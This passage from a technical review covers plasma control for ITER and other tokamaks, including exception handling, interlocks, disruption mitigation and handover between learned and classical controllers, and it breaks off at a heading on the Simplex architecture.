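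A simulation running at 30 times real speed takes 0.1 seconds to predict the next 3 seconds. A supervisor could compare five possible responses one after another in half a second and still have 2.5 seconds to act. Checking the stability of each predicted plasma would take more time and requires an accurate equilibrium and detailed profiles. Humphreys and colleagues identify making this check fast enough as the main challenge.

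Under the 2015 design, ITER's forecaster will generally assume that the plasma follows its planned waveforms, with some allowance for delays and errors, rather than simulate all of the feedback in detail. It must still include actuator limits. In DIII-D shot 193277, for example, a forecast without the lower bound on beam power would have shown the power falling as the policy requested. The plasma may also depart from the plan if a learned controller behaves unexpectedly outside its training range, so the forecaster may need a model of the policy.

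Engineers have integrated RAPTOR into real-time control systems on TCV, JET, ASDEX Upgrade and RFX, according to *Kinetic Equilibrium Prediction at TCV using RAPTOR and FBT* (2026). On TCV and ASDEX Upgrade, it has estimated the plasma's present state by combining a simulation with measurements. A large difference between the two can reveal a faulty sensor. ITER's plasma changes more slowly, which gives RAPTOR time to simulate the plasma's future state.

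A second method measures the distance to a controllability boundary, beyond which the controllers can no longer hold the plasma. For vertical control, a common measure is ΔZ_max, the largest vertical displacement from which the coils can bring the plasma back. If ΔZ_max is falling at a steady rate r towards a limit C, the time left is

t = (ΔZ_max − C) / r.

With invented values of 12 cm for ΔZ_max, 8 cm for C and 1 cm per second for r, the control system has 4 seconds to act. If the estimate of ΔZ_max could be wrong by 2 cm either way, the time available is between 2 and 6 seconds. A controller can also act on this distance continuously, making weak corrections far from the boundary and stronger ones close to it. This is ordinary feedback, and it becomes exception handling when the control system has to change its method to stay within the boundary.

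The third method predicts an event directly from data, using a neural network or a simpler extrapolation. Simple physics calculations, such as estimates of vertical stability, already run in real time, but only machine learning can approximate detailed turbulence models within milliseconds. Hiro Farre Kaga, who works on learned predictors at Princeton, made a broader claim to the American Nuclear Society, that machine learning is the only way to model the plasma that quickly (*PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). He also cites a tearing-mode experiment that gave roughly 200 milliseconds of warning. On ITER, that would be too short to switch microwave power between launchers, although tearing modes may also develop more slowly there.

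### When a forecast is useful

In the 2020 talk, Humphreys and colleagues list five requirements for a forecast that a controller can use. They present these as personal views, not as ITER policy. The list resembles the one Sabbagh gave for disruption predictors in 2018, but it also requires each warning to point to a particular control action.

Two learned predictors from DIII-D and the vertical-control margin compare as follows on the five requirements:

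| Requirement | Vertical-control margin | Tearability, 2024 version | DPRF disruptivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific problem | Yes | Yes | No, but it can show which inputs raised the risk |
| Continuous measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real time | Yes, in related form on DIII-D | Yes | Yes |
| Action and lead time | Lower the elongation, seconds ahead in ITER's plans | Change heating and shape, 200 to 300 ms ahead in two shots | Ramp down, typically about 240 ms ahead |
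| Ready for ITER before operation | Probably, from a physics model | No, trained on DIII-D | No, trained on DIII-D |

The vertical-control margin does best because engineers can calculate it for a new machine. This does not make it more accurate than the learned predictors, and it covers only one kind of failure. Humphreys and colleagues allow a last alarm as an exception to the first requirement, so a general predictor like DPRF could still serve as one.

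The hardest requirement for learned predictors is to be ready before ITER operates. ITER's operators must test every planned shot in simulation before running it, including the planned responses to likely exceptions. A predictor that must be trained on ITER data would not be ready for the first shots. Humphreys and colleagues suggested in 2015 that engineers could train data-driven models on physics simulations, and in 2020 that predictors could improve as operation continues. Simulated training data would solve the shortage of examples, but the predictor would also learn the simulation's errors.

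### A power-supply failure at high current

*Design of the ITER Plasma Control System for Disruption Prevention and Mitigation* lists power-supply failures among the faults that exception handling must cover. One such failure would be a supply for the vertical-control coils beginning to lose voltage while ITER is running at 15 MA.

A health monitor detects that the power supply is weakening and estimates how much voltage will be available over the next few seconds. The simulation runs ahead with the reduced voltage and predicts that the vertical-control margin will become too small. In a candidate scheme from the 2020 talk, this first warning comes more than 4 seconds ahead.

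The control system then tries to avoid the problem by giving stability more weight than the exact plasma shape and by lowering the elongation and internal inductance. The power-supply system may also be able to switch to a spare unit locally. If either measure restores the margin, the shot continues.

If the margin keeps shrinking and crosses the warning limit, the supervisor tries to recover. It overrides the normal shape and profile targets, moves the plasma to a more controllable position, and can switch to an alternative scenario that the remaining supplies can sustain. The plasma can return to the original programme once the margin is large enough again.

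If recovery fails, the supervisor has to order a soft stop early, because ITER's normal ramp-down takes 80 seconds or more, and even one ten times faster would take 8 seconds. The scheme's later warning should come more than 2 seconds before the alarm, and the alarm more than 2 seconds before the vertical displacement event (VDE). A soft stop that began at the alarm would probably not finish in time. The earlier steps therefore have to make the plasma stable enough to survive the ramp-down, even if they cannot save the experiment.

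At the alarm stage, the control system overrides most other goals and prepares for a vertical displacement event (VDE). If it loses control, it requests mitigation through the separate interlock system.

A sudden failure would not be forecast and might leave no time for recovery or a soft stop. The outcome would then depend on the plasma's margin just before the fault, which is a good reason to keep away from the boundary even when nothing seems wrong. At a much lower current, the filtering step might select a milder response to the same fault, because a disruption would do less damage.

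### Where the design and tests stand

ITER's engineers have finished the control design for a much easier first campaign than the one now planned. *Overview of the preliminary design of the ITER plasma control system* describes initial exception-handling schemes for faults in essential equipment and for disruption protection. Snipes, De Vries and colleagues later reported in *ITER plasma control system final design and preparation for first plasma* that the final design for first plasma was complete. That plasma was to carry at most 1 MA for up to a few seconds, so it needed very little disruption management.

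Under the revised plan, the goal of the first research phase is a plasma current of about 7.5 MA for more than 100 seconds. At the same inductance, a 7.5 MA plasma stores 56 times the magnetic energy of a 1 MA plasma. Microwave power for this phase doubles from 20 to 40 MW, and later rises to 67 MW for deuterium-tritium operation. The control system will have more heating available, but also more microwave sources to coordinate and more possible equipment faults.

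*Progress in the ITER Plasma Control System design* (Vu, De Vries and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on magnetic, fuelling and heating control and on initial disruption avoidance is well underway. The team records the design in an engineering database and implements it in a simulation platform, where it also tests how the functions work together. *Strategy to systematically design and deploy the ITER plasma control system* (de Vries, Cinque and De Tommasi, 2024) describes the process for developing the design.

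Fuelling is one of the more complete examples. *Fueling modeling and control for ITER start of research operation* (Weldon, Sanchez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) simulates gas and pellet injection together with the actuator manager and the monitoring of density limits. The model included the delay as gas travels through ITER's long pipes, and the simulated system handled actuator failures effectively. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Garcia, Barrera and colleagues, 2026) reports test results from a dedicated gateway between plasma control and the interlocks.

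The core of ITER's control system has also controlled real plasmas on KSTAR, where engineers ran it for 38 pulses between 9 and 20 March 2026, including four for commissioning (ITER, 2026). It produced its first plasma on 10 March. The targets were a plasma current of 0.1 MA and a flat top of 100 milliseconds. The current exceeded 0.2 MA, and the plasmas lasted about 0.8 seconds at first and more than a second in later experiments. The team started plasmas in three different ways and ran two diagnostics in sync with the control system.

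These tests show that the software can run a superconducting tokamak, but only at about a tenth of KSTAR's design current. The published results cover start-up, timing and integration, not recovery from faults. ITER plans to add more control functions in later campaigns. Introducing deliberate faults, such as a disconnected sensor or a reduced heating limit, would be a useful next test because the consequences on KSTAR are small.

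The evidence for each part of the design differs:

| Part | Specified for ITER | Built or tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local and central exception handling | Functions, classes and layers | In use on ASDEX Upgrade |
| Faster-than-real-time forecasting | Main functions, with details still open in 2015 | ITER shots simulated offline, RAPTOR run in real time on other tokamaks |
| Control of distance to a boundary | Runs alongside normal feedback | Vertical control tested on DIII-D |
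| Handling of fuelling failures | Part of the design for the first research phase | Simulated |
| Core control software | Common framework for all control functions | Start-up tests on KSTAR |

Neural networks fit into this design mainly as forecasters and monitors. Humphreys and colleagues named them as a possible forecasting method in 2015. *Design and Implementation of Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Paret, Iglesias and colleagues, 2025) describes software under development at ITER that includes a neural network to monitor magnet power supplies. It will warn operators but will not change the plasma. In principle, the same kind of monitor could provide the early warning in the power-supply example, but it would first need a tested connection to exception handling.

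Early results on ordinary equipment show that forecasting failures could be difficult. Bécoulet, Delaplagne and colleagues (2025), in *AI – Digital Transformation*, report a trial on ITER's cooling pumps in which a learned detector flagged three of four trips about 4 hours ahead. For a cooling fan, signs appeared 30 minutes before the trip. In most cases, however, the data contained no sign of the failure, partly because the equipment lacked suitable sensors or recorded too slowly. The team concluded that practical use needs much more work.

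ITER also plans to train a "world model" on data from existing tokamaks. At an April 2026 workshop, ITER's Simon McIntosh described it as a way to simulate pulses in advance and anticipate faults (ITER, 2026). The first eight processors for ITER's AI work arrived in March.

None of these projects puts a neural network in control of ITER's plasma. A learned controller could probably fit into the continuous-control layer, where the supervisor could change its targets or replace it. Under the 2015 requirements, every control algorithm must be based on a model of how the plasma and machine respond. A policy trained in a suitable simulator might meet this requirement, but engineers would still have to show before each shot that it can handle expected disturbances and selected faults.

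## Plasma control, interlocks and safety systems

On ITER, a learned controller would run inside the plasma control system (PCS), with two more protective systems behind it. Winter, Campbell and colleagues, in *Status of the ITER Plasma Control System Conceptual Design*, set out this three-tier structure in 2009, and ITER still uses it:

| Tier | What it protects | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
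| Plasma control system | The experiment, by keeping the plasma within operating limits | Continuously |
| Central interlock system | The investment, meaning the machine and its equipment | When the PCS responds inadequately or a fault threatens the machine |
| Central safety system | People and the environment | When a failure puts either in danger |

The PCS's limits are tighter than the interlock's. If a coil could carry at most 45 kA, for example, the PCS might change its targets at 42 kA and the interlock might shut down the power supply at 44 kA (invented figures). The interlock therefore acts only if the PCS has failed to correct the problem or end the shot in time.

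Each plant system, such as cooling or heating, has a local interlock. The central interlock takes over when a fault in one plant system affects others (Brans, 2020, *Advancing the ITER interlock system*). Hardwired loops handle the fast discharge of the superconducting coils without central coordination, which keeps that function as simple as possible.

### Why the tiers are separate

If the plasma control system and the interlock shared a computer, one crash could disable both. ITER's fast interlock runs its protection logic on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The interlock uses two sets of hardware in different places, so a fire or earthquake is unlikely to destroy both.

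Plasma control and interlock systems use different software because they change at different rates. Physicists revise control algorithms and targets from one experiment to the next, while interlock logic has to stay simple and change rarely so that engineers can test it thoroughly.

The ITER Organization's *Advanced Protection System Development* (2025), a specification for contractors, puts the fast interlock in a higher quality class than conventional control. The interlock's functions carry safety integrity levels from SIL-1 to SIL-3 under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Each level allows a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below. In a presentation on fast machine protection, ITER (2016) set a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 1,100 years of continuous operation.

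IEC 61508 does not fit these systems perfectly. The ITER Organization notes that they mainly protect the investment, not people, so engineers have to reinterpret some of the standard's goals. *Challenges for application of IEC61508 to systems for investment protection containing FPGA* (2021) adds a challenge it treats as unique to fusion: interlocks must detect physics events and reach the actuators within milliseconds, and sometimes microseconds. A low hardware failure rate also does not show whether an interlock's threshold is set correctly.

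### From measurement to injector

ITER's last defence against a disruption is a set of injectors that fire pellets of frozen hydrogen, neon or a mixture of the two and shatter them on the way into the plasma. *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025) describes 24 injectors in the equatorial ports and three in the upper ports, with the first injection into a plasma due in 2034.

Only the interlock can fire them. Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues, in *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, describe the steps in a preliminary design from 2014–2016:

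1. The PCS detects or predicts a plasma event that will end the shot, such as a thermal quench or a loss of vertical control, or an equipment fault likely to cause a disruption.
2. It estimates the heat and forces from a disruption and compares them with the machine's limits. If the machine can tolerate them, no injector fires.
3. Throughout the shot, it works out which injectors should fire and when, based on the plasma's state and which injectors are ready. It keeps sending the latest injection scheme to the interlock.
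4. It sends a trigger decision to the interlock. The interlock can also decide without the PCS, for example after a fatal plant fault.
5. The interlock fires the injectors according to the stored scheme and notifies other plant systems so that they can shut down.

One confirmation check distinguishes a thermal quench from harmless events that also cause a sudden temperature drop. It requires the drop to exceed both the noise and the drops those events cause. Another, the load check, avoids firing pellets into a plasma that could disrupt without damage. Researchers also need some unmitigated low-current disruptions in ITER to learn how they develop. If too few injectors are ready, the PCS orders a slow ramp-down before a disruption is imminent.

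The load thresholds for mitigation have changed with the wall material. Pautasso and colleagues expected heat to require mitigation above about 25 MJ of thermal energy or 5 MA of current, and forces to require it above about 8 MA. With a tungsten wall, Jachmich expects no melting from the current quench up to 11–12 MA, but forces still require mitigation from 8–9 MA.

Because the interlock stores the injection scheme, it can still fire the right injectors if the PCS crashes. Humphreys and colleagues illustrate how the scheme might change as a vertical displacement develops. The initial scheme would fire five injectors against heat loads, then five more against runaway electrons 20 milliseconds later. After a forecast warning, the PCS changes this to three against heat loads, then five against runaway electrons 15 milliseconds later. Once software detects the displacement, the interlock receives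 a trigger request and fires the injectors. In their talk, they describe this scheme as still in flux.

Most of the delay comes from the pellets. According to Snipes (2013), the PCS must update the injection settings every millisecond. The pellets must also leave in sequence with less than a millisecond of timing variation (Karkinsky, Marqueta and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing NI FPGA-based platform with MXIe interface*).

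| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| PCS updates the injection scheme | Every 1 ms |
| Interlock processes a signal and sends its command | 0.04 to 0.09 ms |
| Injectors release pellets in sequence | Less than 1 ms of variation |
| Material reaches the plasma and takes effect | About 20 to 30 ms after the trigger |

At 1,800 km/h, a pellet takes 20 milliseconds to travel 10 metres. Voting in the interlock adds almost no delay by comparison, but waiting for more plasma measurements can use up time that the pellets need to reach the plasma. *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) describes the trigger as a balanced decision that control can no longer prevent the disruption.

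### Why interlocks vote

An interlock can fail by not acting when it should or by acting without cause. Suppose that each channel, made up of a sensor and its electronics, has a 1% chance of either failure, and that channels fail independently (invented figures):

| Rule for acting | Fails to act | Acts without cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.01% | 2% |
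| Both of two channels | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three channels | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of failure, and ITER's engineers found in 2016 that it offered the best combination of availability and reliability. The 2025 specification describes a scheme called 1oo2D, in which two chassis share their inputs and check themselves and each other. A chassis that finds a fault switches off its own outputs, and the other protects the machine until the control system has ended the pulse. This scheme provides similar availability to two-out-of-three voting with less infrastructure, but its firmware can be more complex.

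Events that develop slowly leave more time to confirm that they are real. A detector for the loss of superconductivity in an ITER magnet, for example, can take up to a second to rule out a false alarm.

### Ending a pulse by a deadline

Garcia and colleagues explain that an immediate interlock shutdown causes large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine and seriously reduces its availability. Some faults don't require an immediate shutdown, so ITER's engineers have developed a function called emergency pulse termination that gives the PCS time to ramp the plasma down.

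Each interlock event maps to one of 42 stop codes. For each code, a table sets deadlines for up to 32 actions, such as switching off heating, discharging magnets or firing the mitigation system. Each action has a countdown, and the interlock requests the action when the countdown reaches zero. A new event can shorten a deadline but not extend it.

Suppose a cooling fault allows 120 seconds and the PCS starts an 80-second ramp-down. After 30 seconds, another fault sets a 20-second deadline. The counter drops from 90 to 20, but the ramp-down still needs 50 seconds. The PCS has to switch to a faster ramp-down, or the interlock will end the pulse.

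The electronics check for new events every 100 microseconds and monitor a heartbeat signal from the PCS. Engineers have tested a prototype on a platform that closely replicates real operation. ITER will need the finished system when integrated commissioning begins.

### Coil, power-supply and wall protection on present machines

Present tokamaks spread these functions across control software, power supplies and separate protection computers. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* gives a simple example for coil currents. The systems controller modelled in *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) limits how fast each requested current can change, and can then limit the current itself:

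I_new = clip(I_old + clip(dI/dt, −r, r)·Δt, I_low, I_high)

Here r is the maximum rate of change, Δt is the time step, and "clip" replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest limit.

Limits on individual coils cannot prevent every dangerous combination. The force on a coil depends on its own current multiplied by the magnetic field from the other coils and the plasma, roughly

F_i = I_i·Σ_j c_ij·I_j,

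where the constants c_ij depend on the geometry. Every current can be within its limit while the total force on one coil is too high. This matters for a learned controller because it may find combinations of currents that operators have never used.

NSTX-U's coil protection system therefore calculates forces as well as checking currents. A requirements document from the Princeton laboratory that runs the machine (PPPL, 2012) lists the plasma current as an input along with the coil currents. The laboratory's engineers also planned to run a second copy of the calculation, with slightly lower limits, in the computer that commands the power supplies. That copy could start a gentler shutdown before the protection system tripped.

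On TCV, the coil power supplies have their own controllers, separate from the plasma controller. De la Fuente, Cherix and colleagues (2023) describe an upgrade that lets these controllers take digital voltage references directly from the plasma control computer.

TCV has also tested software that steers coil currents away from their limits. Frattolillo, Mele and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an ITER-relevant QP-based Current Limit Avoidance algorithm*, predict the current at which each coil will settle. If every prediction is within its limits, the software changes nothing. Otherwise, it searches for the correction that minimises

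δyᵀWδy + δIᵀQδI, subject to I_low ≤ I₀ ≤ I_high,

where δy is the change in plasma shape, δI is the change in coil currents, I₀ contains the predicted currents, and W and Q are weights. The team tested this by artificially lowering the limits on one or more circuits. The software belongs to plasma control and does not replace an interlock, but it makes a trip less likely.

The clearest published examples of interlocks and safety systems at DIII-D and KSTAR are the rules that switch off microwaves or beams the plasma cannot absorb, and KSTAR's paired detectors for its superconducting coils.

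### The argument from interlocks

These protections suggest an argument for letting a neural network control the plasma without safety certification. If an independent interlock will stop the shot before anything serious happens, the quality of the network affects only the experiment. This argument has four premises:

1. The interlock covers every way the controller could cause serious damage.
2. It acts before the damage occurs.
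3. It does not depend on the inputs that misled the controller.
4. Its own action is harmless.

The argument is fairly strong for people and the environment, because ITER protects them with a separate safety system. Each of its premises is only partly true for the machine.

Interlocks cover hardware limits well. A policy that requests too much coil current will trip a current limit whether the cause is a bad sensor or poor training. But a policy can also bring the plasma close to a tearing mode or loss of vertical control while every current and temperature is within its limits. An interlock can respond to that only if someone has written a detector for the plasma condition. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) makes a similar point about mitigation by comparison with a car, where airbags and seat belts do not remove the need for a steering wheel and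 brakes.

Whether the interlock acts in time depends on the type of damage. Its electronics are fast enough for almost anything, but the pellets take 25 milliseconds to reach the plasma, and a thermal quench lasts one millisecond. Pellets triggered when the quench begins therefore arrive after the plasma's heat has reached the wall. Protecting the wall from this heat requires predicting the disruption, and disruption predictors make errors. Pellets triggered late can still help with the current quench, which lasts much longer.

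The interlock's electronics are more independent of the plasma control system (PCS) than its measurements are. Frattolillo and colleagues say that critical infrastructure should use different hardware and software to avoid common-mode failures, where one cause disables several protections. ITER keeps the core interlock logic on separate FPGAs. However, its Advanced Protection System, the part of the interlock that handles plasma-related protection, can receive data from ordinary diagnostics, and the PCS supplies the injection scheme. Isolating the critical logic prevents a software fault from spreading, but does not correct a wrong measurement that the interlock and the PCS both use.

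A sensor shared by the controller and the interlock can matter more than the reliability of either. Suppose the controller fails dangerously in one shot in 100 and the interlock misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If they fail independently, both fail in one shot in 100,000. If a fault in the shared sensor also makes both fail in one shot in 1,000, they fail together about 100 times as often.

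The heartbeat shows that the PCS is still running, but it would stay normal even if a policy sent bad commands on time in every cycle.

A trip is not always harmless. Disabling the power supply for vertical control removes the force that holds an elongated plasma in place, and the resulting displacement can cause a disruption. TCV's protection system has caused a disruption by disabling hardware after it misclassified a deliberate ramp-down.

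A mitigated disruption is much better for ITER than an unmitigated one. Jachmich lists a design goal of keeping the heat and forces of a mitigated disruption low enough that it does not count against the machine's disruption budget. Questions remain about runaway electrons, and nobody can test the full system on ITER until the 2030s. *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) points out that even successful mitigation reduces operating time.

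Emergency pulse termination reduces harm by giving the plasma control system (PCS) time to end the shot gently. But if the learned controller caused the problem, using it for the ramp-down may make things worse. The extra time is useful only if the PCS has another way to control the plasma.

A learned controller does not need the same certification as the interlock if engineers have shown that the interlock covers the relevant failures. They still need evidence of how the controller fails and how often it will trigger the interlock.

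### When trips are frequent

A controller that never damages the machine can still be useless if it keeps tripping the interlock. Let a normal shot take t hours, including preparation, and let a trip add r hours. If a share p of shots trip, the number of completed shots in T hours is

N = T(1 − p) / (t + p·r).

With T = 16, t = 0.5 and r = 2 (invented figures), raising the trip rate from 1% to 20% cuts the number of completed shots from about 30 to 14. The consequences could be worse for a power plant. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Maris and colleagues in which even moderate disruption rates raise the cost of electricity enough to threaten commercial viability.

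Frequent trips also make the machine less safe, because each trip is another chance for the protection to fail. Strait and colleagues' limits for ITER allow one or two unmitigated disruptions above 8.4 MA over the machine's lifetime. If mitigation works 99% of the time, 100 disruptions at such currents would include one unmitigated disruption on average. If it works 95% of the time, 20 disruptions would.

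Engineers can reduce the number of full trips by adding a milder response first. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (2025) describes this approach on a Swiss cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. An extra set of interlocks checks for invalid measurements, high beam losses and changes of more than 20% in the extracted current. After the first alarm, the learning agent returns to its last valid action, with a small change to avoid repeating the problem. If that fails, the software halts the agent until the current has been stable for at least 40 seconds. The software also logs the time, type and cause of every event.

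A tokamak could use the same logging, but not the whole response. Neither repeating the last valid voltages nor halting the policy for 40 seconds would hold an elongated plasma, so another controller has to take over within milliseconds.

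## Handover between learned and classical controllers

Control of a plasma can pass between controllers in two ways. In a scheduled handover, operators set the time before the shot. In a triggered handover, or fallback, a monitor triggers the switch when it detects a problem. Learned controllers have taken over on schedule on several tokamaks, and on some they have also handed control back on schedule. A fallback is harder because its timing is unplanned and the problem may already be affecting the plasma.

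Classical systems already switch control laws mid-shot when the plasma moves off a solid surface and forms an X-point (Adishchev et al.).

### Scheduled handovers

On TCV, a classical controller holds the new plasma's position and current until the control system switches to the network, at 0.0872 seconds in the shot described earlier. Degrave and colleagues started every training episode from the plasma state at handover, reconstructed from a previous shot, so the network had trained on roughly the plasma it would receive. The plasma's low elongation at handover also kept the vertical instability weak. For an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel, the team had to train from a different starting state. At the end of the shot described earlier, the network brought the plasma back to its handover condition and then began the ramp-down itself, although this would have been a convenient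 point to return control to the classical controller.

The newer TCV controller by Wang and colleagues takes over gradually. In shot 87970 it became active at 0.175 seconds, and the software interpolated linearly from the preprogrammed references to the network's over the next 25 milliseconds. Classical loops drove the coils and held the vertical position throughout, so a poor transition could have distorted the plasma's shape without interrupting vertical control.

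On DIII-D, the learned module can override the standard shape control mid-shot. Subbotin and colleagues used this to test their networks at the tail end of shots, to avoid disturbing other groups' experiments. The networks have no memory to initialise, so they can issue their first command within one control cycle. They were trained for takeovers during the flat top with the plasma already close to its target shape, so the tests provide little evidence of how they would handle a plasma that is far off target.

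The EXL-50U team has tried scheduled handovers with two learned controllers. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that controls the plasma current and position through the solenoid and ten other coils. Operators choose PID or learned control before the shot. In shot 12204, the network took over at 300 milliseconds through a 10-millisecond transition and ran until 950 milliseconds. PID continued to control the fast vertical coils inside the vessel.

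Compared with PID control in a similar shot, the network reduced the average radial offset from 16 to 5 millimetres, but the largest error in plasma current rose from 19 to 32 kA. The network also drove the currents in four of the coils close to zero and relied more on the pair with the strongest effect on radial position. An unplanned return to PID would therefore start from coil currents far from those in PID's feedforward programme. Guo and colleagues say that the machine needs a fallback PID controller and a protective interlock, but they do not report testing the fallback.

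### Vertical control on EXL-50U and shot 20177

Xing and colleagues trained the second EXL-50U controller, a policy that sets the voltage of the fast vertical coils between -180 and 180 V based on the plasma's vertical position. Training episodes ended if the plasma moved 5 cm from its target, so the policy never learned to recover from a larger displacement.

They first compared controllers in a simulation of shot 16235, after designing the learned ones on a different shot. The target position rose by 5 cm and came back within a quarter of a second:

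| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical (RMS) voltage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| Policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Policy with an integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

The plain policy settled fastest and used the least voltage, but its time-weighted error was twice PID's. Adding an integral term to correct persistent errors gave the best tracking.

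On the machine, the policy took over in more than ten shots, each time for a set window before control returned to the operational system. Xing and colleagues compared PID from 450 to 550 milliseconds with the policy from 550 to 650 milliseconds in seven shots. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. PID always came first, so changes in the plasma between the two windows could explain some of the voltage difference.

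Shot 20177 shows the weakness of a fixed control window. A frozen policy was scheduled to control the plasma from 550 to 750 milliseconds. For the first 100 milliseconds, the plasma current was near its flat top and the plasma stayed close to its target. Then the current began to ramp down, the vertical oscillation grew and the plasma drifted away from its target, but the policy stayed in control until the scheduled end. Large vertical motion followed the return to the operational system.

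Xing and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. They treat the motion after 750 milliseconds as outside the test. In shot 19727, where a classical model-based controller ran during the test window, the plasma also left its target after the window closed, so the learned policy may not have caused what happened after control returned to the operational system. Still, in shot 20177 the operational system took over a plasma that was already oscillating.

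Several signals could have prompted an earlier return:

| Signal | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plasma current leaving its flat top | Changes as soon as the difficult phase begins | Does not show whether control is getting worse |
| Growing vertical oscillation | Measures the problem directly | Takes several oscillations to confirm, and some EXL-50U plasmas swing by about 5 cm under PID anyway |
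| Gap between the measured position and a model's prediction | Can reveal a mismatch before the plasma has moved far | Needs an accurate model |
| Voltage command close to its limit | Shows that the policy has little control left | May come too late |

The plasma current looks like the best signal for triggering the return to the classical controller. If the ramp-down was planned, operators could have scheduled the return for 650 milliseconds without a detector. If it was not, a simple rule could have triggered the return once the current fell, say, 5% below its flat-top value. The policy could not respond to the drop itself because it does not receive the plasma current as an input. A model-based alarm would be harder to set up. Xing and colleagues had to multiply their model's position signal by 2.6 and 2.3 to match two earlier shots, so the uncorrected prediction would have been well off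 even in ordinary operation.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest a broader version of the same rule for power plants, which would treat anything outside the range covered in training as a failure and activate machine protection. In shot 20177, that would probably have ended the policy's control near 650 milliseconds. It is less clear whether the plasma would have done better afterwards, because the same ramp-down was not run under PID control for comparison. Repeating the shot with the return to PID at 650 milliseconds would help to answer this.

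### What a triggered fallback needs

Besides a monitor, a fallback needs a classical controller that is ready to take over. On DIII-D, for instance, the reconstruction software would have to keep running during learned control so that the standard shape controller has an estimate of the plasma's shape when it starts.

The fallback's internal state also has to match the situation. A PID controller left running in the background accumulates error in its integral term even though its commands go nowhere. In one set of simulations, Xing and colleagues used a proportional gain of 2,000 and an integral time of 5 milliseconds. In volts and metres, that makes the integral gain 2,000/0.005 = 400,000. If the policy holds the plasma 2 millimetres off target for 100 milliseconds, the idle integral term builds up to

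400,000 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 80 V.

This is almost half of the available 180 V, and the PID controller would apply it the moment it took over.

EXL-50U's vertical PID computes each command as the previous command plus a change, which simplifies handover from a learned policy. If the software keeps replacing the "previous command" with the voltage the policy actually applied, PID starts from that voltage with no accumulated error. Handover to a learned controller can need similar care. For example, the average current error that Tracey and colleagues feed to their TCV policy has to be reset when the policy takes over.

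A sudden jump in the command can disturb the plasma even if both controllers work well. One remedy is to blend them,

u = w·u_learned + (1 − w)·u_classical,

where w falls gradually from 1 to 0. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses a weighted combination of this kind to avoid abrupt transitions. But halfway through the blend, a policy that has failed still supplies half of the command. Starting PID from the policy's last voltage has a similar flaw if that voltage was the problem. A smooth transition therefore suits a scheduled handover or a slow loss of accuracy, whereas a policy that is pushing the plasma the wrong way should lose command at once, even at the cost of a jump.

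Finally, the classical controller must be able to hold the plasma it receives. This partly conflicts with a main attraction of learned control, its ability to produce new shapes without a long design effort. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably stabilise their two-plasma configuration, but only after a lot of design work. If engineers must do that work just to have a fallback, learned control saves them much less effort. A fallback that only makes the plasma rounder and ramps it down would take less work to design, but engineers would still need to test it from each shape the policy can produce.

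### How much time there is

An uncontrolled vertical displacement grows as e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. In one millisecond, it grows by 16% at the lower TCV growth rate of 150 per second and about fourfold at the higher rate of 1,400 per second. *Praxist* (2026) gives growth rates of 417 to 470 per second for simulations of a plasma like those in MAST-U.

Suppose that the fallback can recover any displacement up to 5 cm (an invented figure) and that τ is the total time from a displacement occurring to the fallback's voltage taking effect. The monitor then has to raise the alarm by the time the displacement reaches 5 cm × e^(−γτ):

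| Growth rate | Growth in 1 ms | Time to double | Alarm needed by, if τ = 2 ms | Alarm needed by, if τ = 10 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 per second | 1.16 times | 4.6 ms | 3.7 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 440 per second | 1.6 times | 1.6 ms | 2.1 cm | 0.6 mm |
| 1,400 per second | 4.1 times | 0.5 ms | 3 mm | 0.00004 mm |

Xing and colleagues assume a measurement delay of 1 millisecond in their simulations, and their power supply model updates every half millisecond. That leaves about half a millisecond of the two-millisecond allowance to confirm the alarm and switch controllers.

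At 150 per second, even a fairly slow supervisor has enough time. At 1,400 per second, an alarm at 3 millimetres would fall within the 1 to 5 millimetres of average error that counted as good control on EXL-50U, so the monitor would either raise false alarms constantly or act too late. These figures assume that the policy no longer has any effect. There would be more time if it still helped a little, and less if it pushed the wrong way.

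Waiting for a highly elongated plasma to move before handing over control makes little sense. The monitor could act on earlier signs, such as a rising growth rate or conditions outside the training range. Engineers could also leave the fast vertical loop under classical control for the whole shot, as Guo and colleagues did and as DIII-D's system allows. A fallback would then have to replace only the slower control of shape and current. DIII-D's PACMAN framework would be a poor place for a vertical fallback because, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, it is unsuitable for vertical displacement events, which can develop in less than a millisecond.

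### The Simplex architecture

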